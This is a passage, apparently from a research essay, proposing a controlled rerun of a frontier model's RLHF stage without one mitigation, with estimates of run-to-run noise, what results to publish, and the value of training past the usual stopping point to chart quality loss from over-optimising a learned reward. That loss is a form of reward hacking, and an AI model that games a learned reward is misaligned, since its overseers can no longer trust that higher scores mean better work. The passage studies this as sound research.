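A developer could test the trend directly by repeating the RLHF stage of a frontier-scale model from a saved checkpoint, without one mitigation. If the spread between pairs is still 2 points, one pair of runs would measure the gain to within about 4 points, and three pairs to within about 2.3. A single pair can't confirm a 3-point gain, but it could reveal a large benefit or serious harm from the mitigation, or a collapse without it.

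The developer would need to publish both arms' scores from an unrelated judge at several checkpoints, along with response lengths, the number of tuning trials and the stopping rule, but could keep the weights and training data private. Khatri and colleagues published this kind of comparison for verifiable rewards, with fitted curves and an estimate of the variation between runs.

The run without the mitigation would be valuable on its own if the developer continued it past its usual stopping point. No one appears to have published a curve of human-judged quality for a frontier-scale policy trained that far against a learned reward. Such a curve would show how much quality the developer loses by training too long, and therefore how much a mitigation could preserve beyond what early stopping already does.
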